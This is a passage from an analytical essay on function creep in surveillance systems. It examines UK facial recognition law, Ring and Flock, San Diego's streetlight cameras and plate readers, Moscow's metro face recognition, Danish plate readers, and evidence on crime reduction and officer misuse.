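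For years the government maintained that existing law was comprehensive. In December 2025 it opened a consultation, and Jones wrote in the Home Office's *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition* that although a legal framework existed, use "at significantly greater scale" required a more specific framework. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) agreed that the current law does not give the police or the public enough confidence. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) pointed out that the technology had spread through police forces and shops without specific legislation.

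The government replied on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), promising a statute with specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and an independent body to oversee them. The rules will go into the Police Reform Bill, which ministers had not put before Parliament by mid-November. A statutory code of practice will set the detailed standards, and businesses will get a separate code.

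A statute could stop function creep without stopping the expansion, since Parliament might openly approve the same passport searches. Much therefore depends on which limits are in the Act, where changing them would normally take another vote, and which are in a code. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan, but his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists this question first among the missing details.

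#### Searches across databases

The consultation was meant to help decide when police should have access to images on other government databases, according to the Home Office's *Options assessment*. The department's announcement of the outcome does not mention passport or immigration photographs. Its main new restriction, that police use must be "intelligence led", covers the use of cameras in an area and would not limit a detective's search of stored pictures.

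Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, proposes a tiered system in which riskier searches of databases outside law enforcement need higher-level approval. This seems a sensible way to allow the search in the murder case but not the one in the shoplifting case. The system would also have to cover the new matching service, because a rule that covers only written requests would have no effect once officers no longer had to make them.

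#### Seriousness, watchlists and authorisation

The planned law would let police use live facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people could be in an area, and only if the use is proportionate. The first condition is weak because some of the thousands of people on a watchlist could always be in a busy part of London. Immigration officers presumably believed that wanted people could be in Holyhead in February, when they found nobody. However, a strict reading of "wanted" would rule out some current practice, such as stopping registered sex offenders who have complied with their conditions. The Home Office probably intends a looser reading, since it presented those stops as a success in the same announcement.

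Proportionality could be a stronger limit if the law defined it. Webster asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would look like. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) calls for a short list of permitted purposes in legislation and independent authorisation for the most intrusive uses, a model it takes from the EU's AI Act. Such a list would address both expansions, because the government would have to ask Parliament before adding overstayers or minor thefts.

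In its announcement, the Home Office offers oversight of police forces but does not mention independent approval before a deployment. Police can reasonably object to prior approval because a suspect may be gone by the time a judge has read the application. That objection applies much less to a planned operation at a port, and hardly at all to a request to search passport photographs to investigate a crime committed last month.

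#### The watchdog

The new body will take over the functions of existing regulators, advise on standards and monitor compliance. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology, a power the present commissioner lacks. Webster still wants to know whether the body will have enough money and expertise, and what audit powers it will get. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO, which regulates data protection, supports responsible police use but insists that data protection law must remain central.

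The watchdog's control over immigration enforcement is harder to predict. The proposal covers public bodies in England and Wales that use these systems for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). But Home Office documents place administrative immigration work under the general data protection rules and reserve the law enforcement rules for criminal cases. If the Bill borrowed that definition of law enforcement, the search for overstayers could fall outside the new law. Parliament could prevent this by naming immigration enforcement in the Act. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform organisation, recommends defining the framework by a tool's purpose and function and covering every public body that enforces the law, including the tax and benefits authorities.

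The Home Office also has a conflict of interest. It will draft the Bill and develop the code, in consultation with the regulator, while one of its own units uses the cameras.

#### Testing for bias

Independent tests for bias by age, sex and race will become compulsory, but testing alone is not enough. The National Physical Laboratory found that at one setting the Police National Database's old software wrongly returned a match in 5.5% of searches for Black people who weren't in the gallery, against 0.04% for white people. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the disparity, then reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. A rule that requires testing but leaves the threshold to the police would have permitted that reversal. Better software should make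 it easier to reduce bias without losing leads, but even with an unbiased algorithm, police could still search passport photos for trivial offences.

Police leaders past and present welcomed the plan. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, expects live facial recognition to catch many more criminals and stressed that "a real police officer" makes the final decision. Dal Babu, a former chief superintendent, emphasised public confidence. The Home Office is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, so the technology will have spread much further by the time the new law arrives. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that digital rights groups had sent the department a joint letter in June 2026 setting out the minimum protections they thought necessary.

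#### Shops and other private users

The consultation concentrated on law enforcement, but a shopper may pass both a police camera van and a supermarket's private camera. Page (2026) argued in *Two cameras, two rules* that future laws must cover both police and private use. Asda, a supermarket chain, tried live facial recognition in five stores in Greater Manchester in 2025. Its system alerted security staff to people it had previously flagged, and Big Brother Watch complained to the data protection regulator (5 Essex Chambers, *The Data Brief*).

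The government now promises a legal code for businesses that use facial recognition to tackle crime, although Webster asks how anyone will enforce it. The Home Office wants this use to complement police work, which could mean common standards of accuracy that would help shoppers. It could also mean that shops and police share watchlists. The code would then need to specify who may add a face and how an innocent person can have theirs removed.

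## How do home cameras, street lights and metro payment gates become police tools?

Police can use cameras they don't own. People buy some devices for purposes that have little to do with police work, such as seeing who is at the door or saving electricity on street lighting. If such a device also records passers-by, police can use it once somebody gives them a way to request, watch or search the recordings.

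### Ring doorbells

Ring, which Amazon owns, sells doorbells and other home cameras that let people see visitors and watch for thieves. Police could once ask Ring owners for footage directly, through a tool called Request for Assistance. Ring closed it in January 2024, according to Sacra's *Flock-Ring Partnership Enables Doorbell Requests*, but later introduced a similar tool, Community Requests. The main difference is that an agency must now send its request through another company's evidence platform, a requirement reported by Police1, a news site for police officers. The request goes to Ring users in a specific area during an active investigation, and each can send videos or ignore it.

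Ring's best example is the investigation of a shooting near Brown University in December 2025. Police in Providence, Rhode Island, asked residents for footage, and within hours seven people had shared 168 videos, according to Ring (2026). One video led police to a new witness, who helped them identify the suspect's vehicle. Sharing was voluntary, and few doorbell owners would object to this use.

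Community Requests is hardly function creep for camera owners, because they agree to each new use before it happens. The people in the videos don't get that choice. *The “Search Party” Backfire* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal site, points out that the cameras also record postal workers and neighbours who never agreed to take part.

In October 2025, Ring and Flock announced a plan to connect Community Requests to Flock's police software. According to Engadget's *Ring calls off partnership with police surveillance provider Flock Safety*, an officer would have entered the place and time of an incident in Flock's Nova or FlockOS and asked nearby Ring owners for video. Owners could still have refused. But officers could have sent requests from a system they also use to search license plate records, which would probably have made requests easier and more frequent. Techdirt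 presented the plan as two companies joining forces to expand police surveillance.

The plan drew much more attention after Ring advertised a different feature, Search Party, during the Super Bowl in February 2026. DW reported that nearly 125 million people watched the game. In the 30-second advertisement, AI helps a family find its lost dog by searching footage from Ring cameras around the neighbourhood. EFF called it a preview of a world in which home cameras could track "human, pet, and otherwise".

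Software that matches dogs would need further work to recognise people, but software for finding people in video already exists. Search Party adds a way for one request to start a search of many households' cameras, and that part would need little change to look for a person. Critics quoted by Biometric Update similarly argued that the shared infrastructure makes expansion easier.

Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, told GeekWire that the company gives customers "100% control" of their data. But in an email to staff, he wrote that Search Party was "first for finding dogs" and imagined a future in which Ring could "zero out crime in neighborhoods". Engadget's *Ring could be planning to expand Search Party feature beyond dogs* reported on the email, which 404 Media had obtained. The email suggests that Siminoff saw the dog search as a foundation for crime prevention, although it doesn't announce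 a search for people and he may not have had one in mind. That reading supports Kornweitz's point that developers build such systems for reuse.

Ring and Flock cancelled their link four days after the game. Both companies said that it had never launched and that Flock had received no videos from Ring customers. Ring said the work would have needed "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, noted that the decision followed the backlash. Both explanations could be true, since a company is less likely to spend extra money on an unpopular project. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) welcomed the decision. Fortune reported in March that the advertisement had also hurt Flock by making people warier of large camera networks, even though it showed only Ring's technology.

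Ring's cameras can also recognise faces through a feature called Familiar Faces. An owner saves pictures of friends and relatives, and the camera identifies them at the door. This is a one-to-many search with a very small gallery. The camera must scan a visitor's face to tell whether the person is familiar, so it also processes the faces of strangers. A class action filed in June 2026 alleges that Ring collects visitors' face data without consent (Hale, 2026, *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*).

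In September, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit over Ring's Familiar Faces feature, arguing that the plaintiffs had not shown that Ring processed their own faces (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). A visitor would find this hard to show, because a doorbell looks the same whether or not its owner has turned the feature on.

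Ring's Familiar Faces has no known police function, but EFF fears that Ring could combine it with Search Party, making it possible to search for one person across a neighbourhood. Community Requests remains in use, and Ring is expanding its neighbourhood network abroad. In *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network*, Sampson (2026) reported on the arrival of Ring Neighbours in Britain that October and asked whether it could make community watch groups an extension of police surveillance.

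### San Diego's street lights

In 2016 San Diego's council approved a $30 million contract with a subsidiary of General Electric to modernise thousands of street lights. The new lights would save the city $2.2 million a year, according to KPBS, a local public broadcaster, and their sensors would collect data on traffic and parking. The sensors also contained cameras. *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance* (Goodman and Paul, 2020) recounts that the city's project director told the press that the cameras were not capturing video at the time.

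The police didn't ask for the street light cameras and apparently didn't know about them for more than a year. In 2018, detectives investigating a murder noticed that one of the street lights overlooked the scene. Late that year, the department gained direct access to the network's footage under its own policies.

San Diego detectives obtained streetlight footage 322 times before the first programme ended in 2020 and described it as critical or helpful in 185 instances, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Cases Using Streetlight Footage*. Those ratings are the department's own and don't show how many cases detectives could have solved without the video. The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a fleeing man, and prosecutors later used the footage to convict the deputy.

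But officers also began using the street-light data for lesser offences. Community activists had understood that police would use it only for serious crimes, but then found them using it to investigate vandalism. During the Black Lives Matter protests of May and June 2020, police accessed the data at least 35 times in five days.

Goodman and Paul doubt that this was simply function creep. They call it "intrusive data-gathering in plain sight" because the contract already allowed cameras and extensive use of the data. A January 2020 report by the city attorney also listed public safety among the purposes of collection. This is a good criticism of the council, which could have read the contract more carefully, but it doesn't show that the council chose police access, which members never discussed when they approved the deal. Most residents learned about the cameras from the news in 2019, the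 journalist Jesse Marx writes in *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”*. The change therefore meets the definition of function creep, although a better-informed council could have foreseen it.

#### A network that the city could not switch off

Civil-rights groups and technology experts formed a coalition, TRUST SD, to oppose police use of the cameras. The council blocked further funding in 2020, and the mayor, Kevin Faulconer, eventually ordered a shutdown. But General Electric had sold the technology to Ubicquia, and the city could not turn off the cameras without also turning off the lights. Ubicquia's chief executive told officials that the units "were not designed for this originally". The company offered to write the necessary software once the city had paid for earlier work.

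Ubicquia offered to keep the cameras available to police for free after the sensors stopped collecting traffic and environmental data. The mayor accepted, then reversed course under pressure. If the deal had gone ahead, the only remaining function of the street lights' sensors and cameras would have been to provide police with video, a use the council had never discussed.

The city finally cut the street light cameras' internet connection, but they kept recording until they failed from lack of maintenance. Until then, police with a warrant could still go to a light and download its footage before it was deleted after five days.

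In November 2020 the San Diego council voted unanimously for a surveillance ordinance, modelled on one in Oakland, and for an advisory board to examine surveillance technology. The ordinance required annual reports on how the city used and shared the data, but it did not ban the cameras. In March 2023 the police department announced public meetings on its proposal to restore some of the smart street lights and add licence plate readers, as Wray (2023) reported in *San Diego police bid to reinstate smart streetlights*.

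The advisory board objected that the police had not supplied enough information about the vendors, the AI or the security of the system. The council approved the system anyway that August, with two members voting against the cameras and three against the plate readers. The police promised to delete video after 15 days and plate records after 30 unless they needed them for an investigation, and to deny certain federal agencies access to the plate data. The new network had 500 cameras, down from about 3,200 in the old one, but it could also record vehicles' movements in a searchable database.

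This return was an expansion rather than function creep, since the police stated what they wanted and the council voted on it. San Diego's advisory board had identified what it didn't know about the system, but because its role was only advisory, it could not make the council wait for answers.

#### The vote in November 2026

The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2025) for the new street light cameras covered violent crime and serious traffic offences, but also felony property crime and "internal personnel investigations". NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reported that, in one such investigation, police had used the plate readers to track one of their officers and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship.

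The department said that it had used plate data in six such investigations and that specific allegations of misconduct were an authorised reason to do so. A force should investigate an officer who may be exploiting a victim, and the street-light policy lists police accountability as a purpose. But tracking the officer also meant tracking a member of the public who had come to the police for protection. If the rules allowed that, they were too broad to limit the system to the uses residents had in mind.

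Under the surveillance ordinance, the council reviews the city's surveillance technologies every year, and its president brought the plate-reader item forward from December. Three members who had supported the readers in 2025 had changed their minds, two of them after learning about the tracking. On 16 November the council voted 7-0 to end police use of Flock and 5-2 to withdraw permission for the street-light cameras. It renewed permission for dozens of other police technologies.

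By noon the next day, all officers except two administrators had lost access, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (PANA, 2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that the immigrant-rights group PANA reposted. The city is having Flock delete the records, except those police had already saved as evidence. *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026) reported that the cameras would come down by 1 February 2027. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut down such a network.

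### Microphones that listen for more than gunshots

San Diego's original sensors also contained microphones. Route Fifty's *Smart streetlight help San Diego police investigate crime* (2019) noted that they could detect gunshots, but KPBS reported that the city had never turned them on.

Some cities buy microphones to detect gunfire. The system classifies short sounds and, if one resembles a shot, sends police an alert with the location. In 2025 Flock, which sells a gunshot detector called Raven, proposed using it to detect human distress as well. Its marketing showed police receiving an alert for screaming. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that microphones meant for gunshots would be used to listen for human voices.

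The proposal could help someone under attack who may be able to scream but not telephone. It would be harder to do well than gunshot detection, because a gunshot nearly always deserves attention, while people also scream in playgrounds, at parties and during football matches. If few screams signal distress, most alerts could be false, as with airline screening, and each false alert could send officers who expect violence towards people who are enjoying themselves.

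A vendor could add distress to the sounds that trigger an alert without installing a new microphone or linking to an outside database. Similarly, ICE's hotlist appears in Flock's menu beside the one for stolen cars. A council that wanted only gunshot detection would have to limit the categories of sound in its contract, since residents can't tell from the hardware which sounds the software detects.

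### Moscow's two face-recognition systems

Moscow's metro introduced Face Pay at more than 240 stations in October 2021. Passengers register a photograph, a bank card and a metro card in an app, and can then pay by looking at a camera on the turnstile. The city's transport chief, Maxim Liksutov, promoted it as a way to travel without a card or phone and, during the pandemic, without touching anything, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Metro Introduces ‘World’s First’ Pay-by-Face System* (2021).

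Sfera, a system operated by Moscow's transport department, identifies people in the metro for the police. Arrests there are often attributed to Face Pay, a separate system that checks the faces of passengers who have registered to pay. Sfera, which Biometric Update describes as "another biometric system", searches for people the authorities want to find, whether or not they have registered for anything.

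Police face recognition in Moscow predates the metro's face-payment gates. Before Face Pay opened, the city had already used face recognition to enforce COVID-19 quarantines, and protesters had complained that police were using it to detain them ahead of rallies, according to a Reuters report on NDTV.

Moscow's Face Pay and the city's wider recognition system are easy to confuse because they share some suppliers. VisionLabs, NtechLab and Tevian provided technology for Face Pay, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometric payments launch at scale in Moscow Metro*. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) reported that the BBC's Russian service had also found VisionLabs and Tevian software in the wider system. Shared suppliers would make it easier to link the data, since systems that use the same software can compare each other's embeddings. But none of these reports shows that police search the payment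 photographs.

Popov (2026), in *Эксперт рассказал об уровне защищенности биометрической системы в метро Москвы*, quotes a metro technology director who says that staff and developers can't see the photographs and that the system works with a "long vector", or embedding. But police could use the embeddings to find someone without seeing a photograph, and a rule about metro employees doesn't restrict the security services. Human Rights Watch (2022) found that Russian law places no meaningful limits on face recognition.

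#### From protesters to draft evaders and migrants

On 12 June 2022, the Russia Day holiday, police used face recognition to help detain 43 people in the metro, including journalists and activists, according to a count by the arrest-monitoring group OVD-Info in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022). Officers told some of them that they were on a "Russia Day bulletin", which suggests that someone had drawn up a list in advance. Police later released several of them without legal consequences. By 2022, police had reportedly detained a total of 141 protesters through Sfera.

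That autumn, during Russia's war in Ukraine, police began targeting people sought for the draft. Human Rights Watch cited seven recent detentions, as well as the case of Yulia Zhivtsova, an activist whom the system wrongly flagged as a draftee. Police released her but charged her with "discrediting the Russian army", which was unrelated to the reason for the stop, so correcting the false match did little to help her.

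Radio Azattyk's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов* reported that police detained about 140 foreigners in a raid on the Moscow metro in August 2026. The interior ministry said they had broken migration law and their names were in a register. It credited "the newest technology", which may mean Sfera or a newer system. The number of foreigners detained is close to the total for protesters, but the two figures count different people.

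No public backlash has reversed any of this. Police collect biometric images of the protesters they detain, so protesting can put a person in the police database. Face Pay has kept growing. By October 2026 more than a million people had registered, and passengers had used it over 240 million times, according to the mayor's figures in Moskva News Agency's *Собянин*. Vedomosti's *Никитин* (2026) reported that by December every operating metro in Russia offered payment by face.

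Function creep at the payment gates is therefore a risk, but it has not been proven. A link to Sfera would give police a recent, clear photograph of each registered passenger, connected to a bank card. This would matter most for people the police have never detained, because the authorities may have no comparable photograph of them.

### Who controlled the link?

| Case | Who controlled the link | Was the change reversed? |
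|---|---|---|
| Ring's police requests | Owners controlled their own videos, and Ring controlled the tool | Ring closed one tool in 2024 and later introduced another |
| Ring's planned link with Flock | The two companies | Yes, before launch |
| San Diego's first street-light cameras | Police controlled their use, and the vendor controlled the shutdown | Yes, but a smaller network with plate readers replaced them |
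| San Diego's second network | The city council, through an annual vote | Yes, in November 2026 |
| Sfera in Moscow | The state | No, and police found new targets |

Ring owners control their own videos, but they can't stop Ring from adding a feature or a neighbour from answering a police request. The company has much more control, as the cancellation of the Flock link showed. It also has a commercial reason to listen to angry customers, though that reason may last only as long as they stay angry.

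Reversing a link is also easier before anyone relies on it. Ring and Flock dropped a service that no officer had used. In San Diego, by contrast, detectives valued the street-light video so much that by 2020 the police were reportedly willing to pay $7 million to run the sensors themselves for a few years.

San Diego's two shutdowns make the most useful comparison because they involved the same city and the same hardware company. In 2020 the mayor ordered a shutdown that the city had no technical means to carry out. Six years later, the council, which had a scheduled review and the power to withdraw permission, ended police access in less than a day. The annual vote didn't prevent the misuse that led to this decision, but it meant that the police needed the council's continuing support to keep the system, whereas Moscow's passengers have no comparable vote on Sfera.

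## Why do these systems expand, and when is expansion justified?

Detectives in San Diego used the street light cameras because they were already installed. A city that wants a new camera network has to find the money, sign a contract and usually hold a vote, but a new use for an existing network may require only a change of settings. The benefit is also easier to see than the harm, because the benefit may be identifying a suspect in a particular murder, while the harm builds up gradually across everyone the cameras record. This imbalance favours expansion, although one country's experience with plate readers suggests that expansion isn't inevitable.

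### Three uses of plate readers in Denmark

*From banal surveillance to function creep* (Pereira and Raetzsch, 2022) compares how Danish car parks, environmental zones and police use cameras that read number plates. Pereira and Raetzsch call this "banal surveillance" because it attracts little attention and people come to accept it for its efficiency. In car parks, the cameras replace barriers and bill drivers automatically. In environmental zones, they look for vehicles that break emission rules. According to Miljoezoner.dk's *Checkpoints*, a June 2020 law covers the zones, and the company Sund & Bælt collects the plate data that the Danish Environmental Protection Agency needs to decide on fines. Pereira and Raetzsch found that tailored design and regulation had kept the zones from collecting everyone's movements in bulk.

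EDRi's *Denmark* (2017), an article from a European network of digital-rights groups, describes how Danish police wanted to store every license plate for 30 days, including those of cars that weren't on their hotlist. The data protection agency objected in March 2015 that blanket storage was unlawful. That December, the justice ministry issued an order, which parliament never debated, allowing 30-day storage only during targeted operations limited in time and area.

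In November 2016 the police declared all 24 fixed camera sites part of targeted operations until the end of 2017. They were soon storing 830,000 records a day of cars nobody was looking for, 90 for every car on the hotlist. At that rate, 30 days of storage comes to about 25 million records. The police replied that the operations were limited because the cameras didn't cover every road and the operations had an end date. But they could extend that date themselves, so in practice they had most of the blanket storage that the data protection agency had rejected.

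The system started at the borders as a tool against serious and organised crime. By the time of Pereira and Raetzsch's study, the police had increased their fixed cameras from 24 to 160 and their car-mounted cameras from 48 to 171, according to a passage quoted in the Independent Institute's *Something is Rotten in the State of Denmark*. The hotlist already included cars with unpaid insurance.

The cameras in the zones and on the police network read plates in the same way, but the bodies that set their limits were different and wanted different things. Parliament gave the zones one task, and an agency that fines drivers of dirty vehicles has little use for a month of journey records. The police interpreted their own limits and had strong reasons to want more data. The comparison therefore can't show how much the law achieved by itself, but it counts against Kornweitz's view that creep is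 inherent in such systems.

### What pushes a system to grow

Some vendors sell a product that gains value as more agencies join. If ten police departments share their cameras, an eleventh that joins can search ten other towns, and each of the ten gains one more at no extra cost. A department that leaves loses access to the others' records. *From Democracies to Autocracies* lists such network effects among the reasons why Flock's system is hard to dismantle. The vendor also has an interest in producing evidence that the network works. Flock advertised that its license plate readers were "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime" in the United States. But Johnny Nhan, an academic who oversaw the company's study, later said he would have done things "much differently", according to 404 Media's *Researcher Who Oversaw Flock Surveillance Study Now Has Concerns About It*.

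A crisis can speed up expansion. After an attack, ministers want to act quickly, and the quickest option is to extend a system the police already run. Once the alarm has passed, nobody has an equally urgent reason to reverse the change. EDRi's *ANPR* records that the Danish government presented a plan to strengthen police data analysis after a terrorist attack in Copenhagen in February 2015. By 2017, the police were connecting their number plate readers to a new platform from Palantir. The attack can't explain the readers themselves, because preparations for them had begun in 2014.

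Laws that restrict data reuse often exempt security work, so they don't bind the agencies most likely to want the data. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data is an extreme case because its limits on handling, keeping and transferring the data don't apply to intelligence, national security or law enforcement. Kornweitz makes a similar point about Europe, where broad police mandates can override purpose limitation and give police access to immigration services' files.

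Access can expand through favours between officers, which need no exemption. Running a search for a colleague takes a minute, earns goodwill and may bring help in return. Neither officer has to propose a new policy, so no superior has to approve one. After enough favours, the access becomes routine. ICE's emailed requests to police in Washington state worked this way.

When several organisations share a system, each can also leave problems for another to fix. Flock points to its customers' choices, and the customers rely on Flock's settings. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal data function creep*, found the same pattern in the background checks that American employers and landlords buy. She compared public and commercial criminal records for 104 New Jersey residents and interviewed people about them. The records contained wrong and misleading information, and some that people had no way of finding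 out about. The agencies that created the records and the companies that sold them escaped accountability, and many people gave up trying to correct the mistakes.

### Six systems in six countries

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, June 2026) traces six systems through ten stages, from the first idea through procurement, testing and rollout to oversight and current state. The six include Flock's readers, Britain's facial recognition vans and Moscow's Sfera. The other three are SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam's software for detecting welfare fraud; Lavender, which the Israeli army used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza; and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system for monitoring people in Xinjiang, China. The researchers had expected larger differences between democracies and autocracies than they found.

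They also found that both centralised and fragmented systems escape oversight. In Moscow and Xinjiang, one authority controls data from many sources, and few institutions can block what it does. Flock's network avoids scrutiny because the company, the police and private customers share responsibility, and none of them is accountable for the whole network. Neither local control of data nor a single national authority is therefore enough to prevent function creep.

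Only SlimmeCheck ended in a formal shutdown. Amsterdam had tested it in a pilot, and officials could cite results showing it performed worse than the existing method. A council that wants to be able to stop a system would do well to decide beforehand what counts as failure.

The study has considerable limits. The researchers chose systems with enough public documentation in English, so they may have missed the most secretive ones, and six cases are too few to show how common anything is. They read most of their sources in July and August 2025, before much of what is now known about Flock came out. They also left the study of features that prevent abuse for later work. The paper can therefore show what abused systems have in common, but not how often systems with the same features stay within their limits. It also describes Sfera as the Moscow metro's payment system, when the payment system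 is Face Pay, which is separate. This error undermines its account of a payment system being used against protesters.

### The case for wider use

Suppose a city bought a camera to catch car thieves, and it recorded a car used to abduct a child. The police lawfully hold the picture, which would help them find the child. Forbidding them to look at it would do very little for other drivers, and the child could die as a result. The same reasoning applies to searches for a murder suspect or a missing person with dementia. Refusing a new use can therefore harm people too, but they are hard to count because nobody keeps statistics on the cases that a forbidden search would have solved.

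Reuse may even mean less surveillance than the alternative, because a city with separate cameras for stolen cars, missing people and hit-and-run drivers would photograph the same people three times.

A system's original purpose doesn't deserve special respect just because it came first. Officials may have picked it to fit a grant, and they couldn't have foreseen every good use. If elected representatives can set up a system for one purpose, they can presumably add another, and voters can punish them for it. A rule that permanently tied every database to its first purpose would let one council bind all its successors.

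Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that plate readers help solve more crimes, which takes offenders off the streets and deters others. He would address abuse through regulation, including a 30-day storage limit, supervisor approval for searches and penalties for misuse. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a libertarian reply to Lehman, also rejects a ban as foolish but recommends requiring a judge's approval for most searches of older records.

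The weakest argument for expansion is that drivers have nothing more to lose once a camera has recorded them. In April 2025, deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, used Flock to help find Edward Abrams-Phillips, who had an outstanding warrant. The search also revealed repeated trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal. The deputies cited those trips, along with a claimed smell of marijuana, to justify searching his car for drugs. Looking for a wanted man was reasonable, but the deputies then treated his legal trips as grounds for suspicion. The democratic argument for expansion is stronger, but it supports only changes that a representative body has chosen.

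### Do the cameras reduce crime?

Researchers can't answer this question from arrest figures, because police might have caught the same people without the technology, or other offenders might take their place. Researchers need to compare places that have the technology with similar places that don't.

The early experiments tested license plate readers on patrol cars. *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, a 2011 trial, covered 30 high-crime places in two jurisdictions and found no detectable effect on car theft. In a 2017 trial, researchers randomly assigned half of 42 hot spots to patrols with plate readers and half to ordinary patrols. The readers helped officers recover more stolen cars but didn't reduce crime, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*.

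Fixed license plate readers might work better than mobile ones because they watch a road all day. Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, studied nearly 100 fixed readers in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police solved more car thefts and robberies after the readers were installed, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other factors.

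The best evidence so far comes from a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists and former police officers, who summarise it in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine. In the year after each of 216 agencies switched on its first fixed camera, car theft fell about 11% relative to a comparison group of about 1,800 other agencies. (Reason Foundation gives the comparison group as 3,108.) Other property crime didn't fall as much, which makes a general drop in crime a less likely explanation.

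The effect on arrests is less certain. The share of car thefts that police solved rose by about 16%, but the rise began before the cameras went live, perhaps because departments bought them during a wider push against car theft. Even if the cameras caused all of it, a 16% increase would raise the national share of car thefts solved only from 8.2%, the 2023 figure, to about 9.5%. Owners were no more likely to get their cars back, although those who did typically got them about six hours sooner. Flock supplied the installation data but did not fund the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026).

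An 11% reduction is worth having but is far below before-and-after figures such as Lynnwood's 58.7%. Car thefts fell 27% in 2025 across the cities in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (2026), so thefts in Lynnwood would probably have fallen even without cameras.

For facial recognition, the most favourable study is *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025). It used differences in when police in 268 cities adopted the technology between 1997 and 2020 to estimate its effect, and found lower rates of serious violence and homicide, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. However, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that the technology was associated with higher arrest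 rates for Black people and lower ones for white people.

These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier study wasn't limited to violent offences. It is also weaker evidence of cause and effect, because it covers a single year and can't show what happened when a city adopted the technology. But a city might adopt face recognition along with other reforms, which could distort the longer study's results too. Croydon's fall in crime is weaker evidence than either study because it was measured without a comparison area, and the police had not released the full evaluation when Statewatch's *Police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* appeared.

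### Wrongful stops, stalking and fear

The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, keeps a database of plate-reader abuses and errors. In one entry from September 2026, police in Lexington, Kentucky, arrived at an innocent couple's home in the middle of the night with guns drawn. Reason Foundation reports that the firm has documented at least 31 cases of innocent drivers stopped because of errors. Cameras misread the plate in only about a third of them, and most of the others involved human mistakes, such as entering the wrong information. We can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because many wrongful stops probably never become public.

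A correct camera reading can also mislead police. In September 2025, a camera in Bow Mar, Colorado, recorded Chrisanna Elser's truck around the time someone stole a parcel. An officer issued her a summons based on that recording and declined to look at Elser's own video. She spent two weeks gathering evidence before the department dropped the case.

Misuse by officers is better documented. A Washington Post investigation, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in August as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, including to stalk women. By late September the Post's count had reached at least 100 police employees, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026). The count probably doubled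 because more people were looking.

One police chief in Georgia ran his former girlfriend's plates about 600 times. Prosecutors in Milwaukee charged a detective with running 20 improper searches after he had been investigating a colleague's misuse of the system. Officers abused databases long before they had plate readers. The Associated Press found more than 325 cases over three years in which police forces had fired, suspended or forced out staff for it. Older searches of vehicle records gave a stalker an address, but a plate reader can also show where a woman went after she moved out.

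The loss of privacy may fall unevenly. *Surveillance Inequality* (Keener, Finn and Baird, 2026) found that plate readers in Hampton Roads, Virginia, were concentrated in mainly Black and poor neighbourhoods. Flock says theft also fell most where it had been worst, so some of the same residents may gain most from the cameras and lose the most privacy to them.

There is much less evidence on protest and public services. Moscow police detained people before holidays because of past protests. This kept those people off the streets, but it doesn't show how many others stayed home out of fear. The Red Crescent workers in Syria feared a link that did not exist, so a rumour of data sharing could plausibly keep people from registering for aid or visiting a clinic, though their case doesn't show how many would stay away. The lack of a measurement is a poor reason to count this harm as zero, particularly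 when an agency wants to link records that people must provide to get help.

### A missing child and an immigration record

A council that has approved cameras to find stolen cars might consider adding two groups to the hotlist: cars linked to missing children, and cars linked to people sought for civil immigration violations. Both additions would use the same cameras and cost almost nothing. The finding on car theft doesn't support either addition, because it concerns a different use of the cameras.

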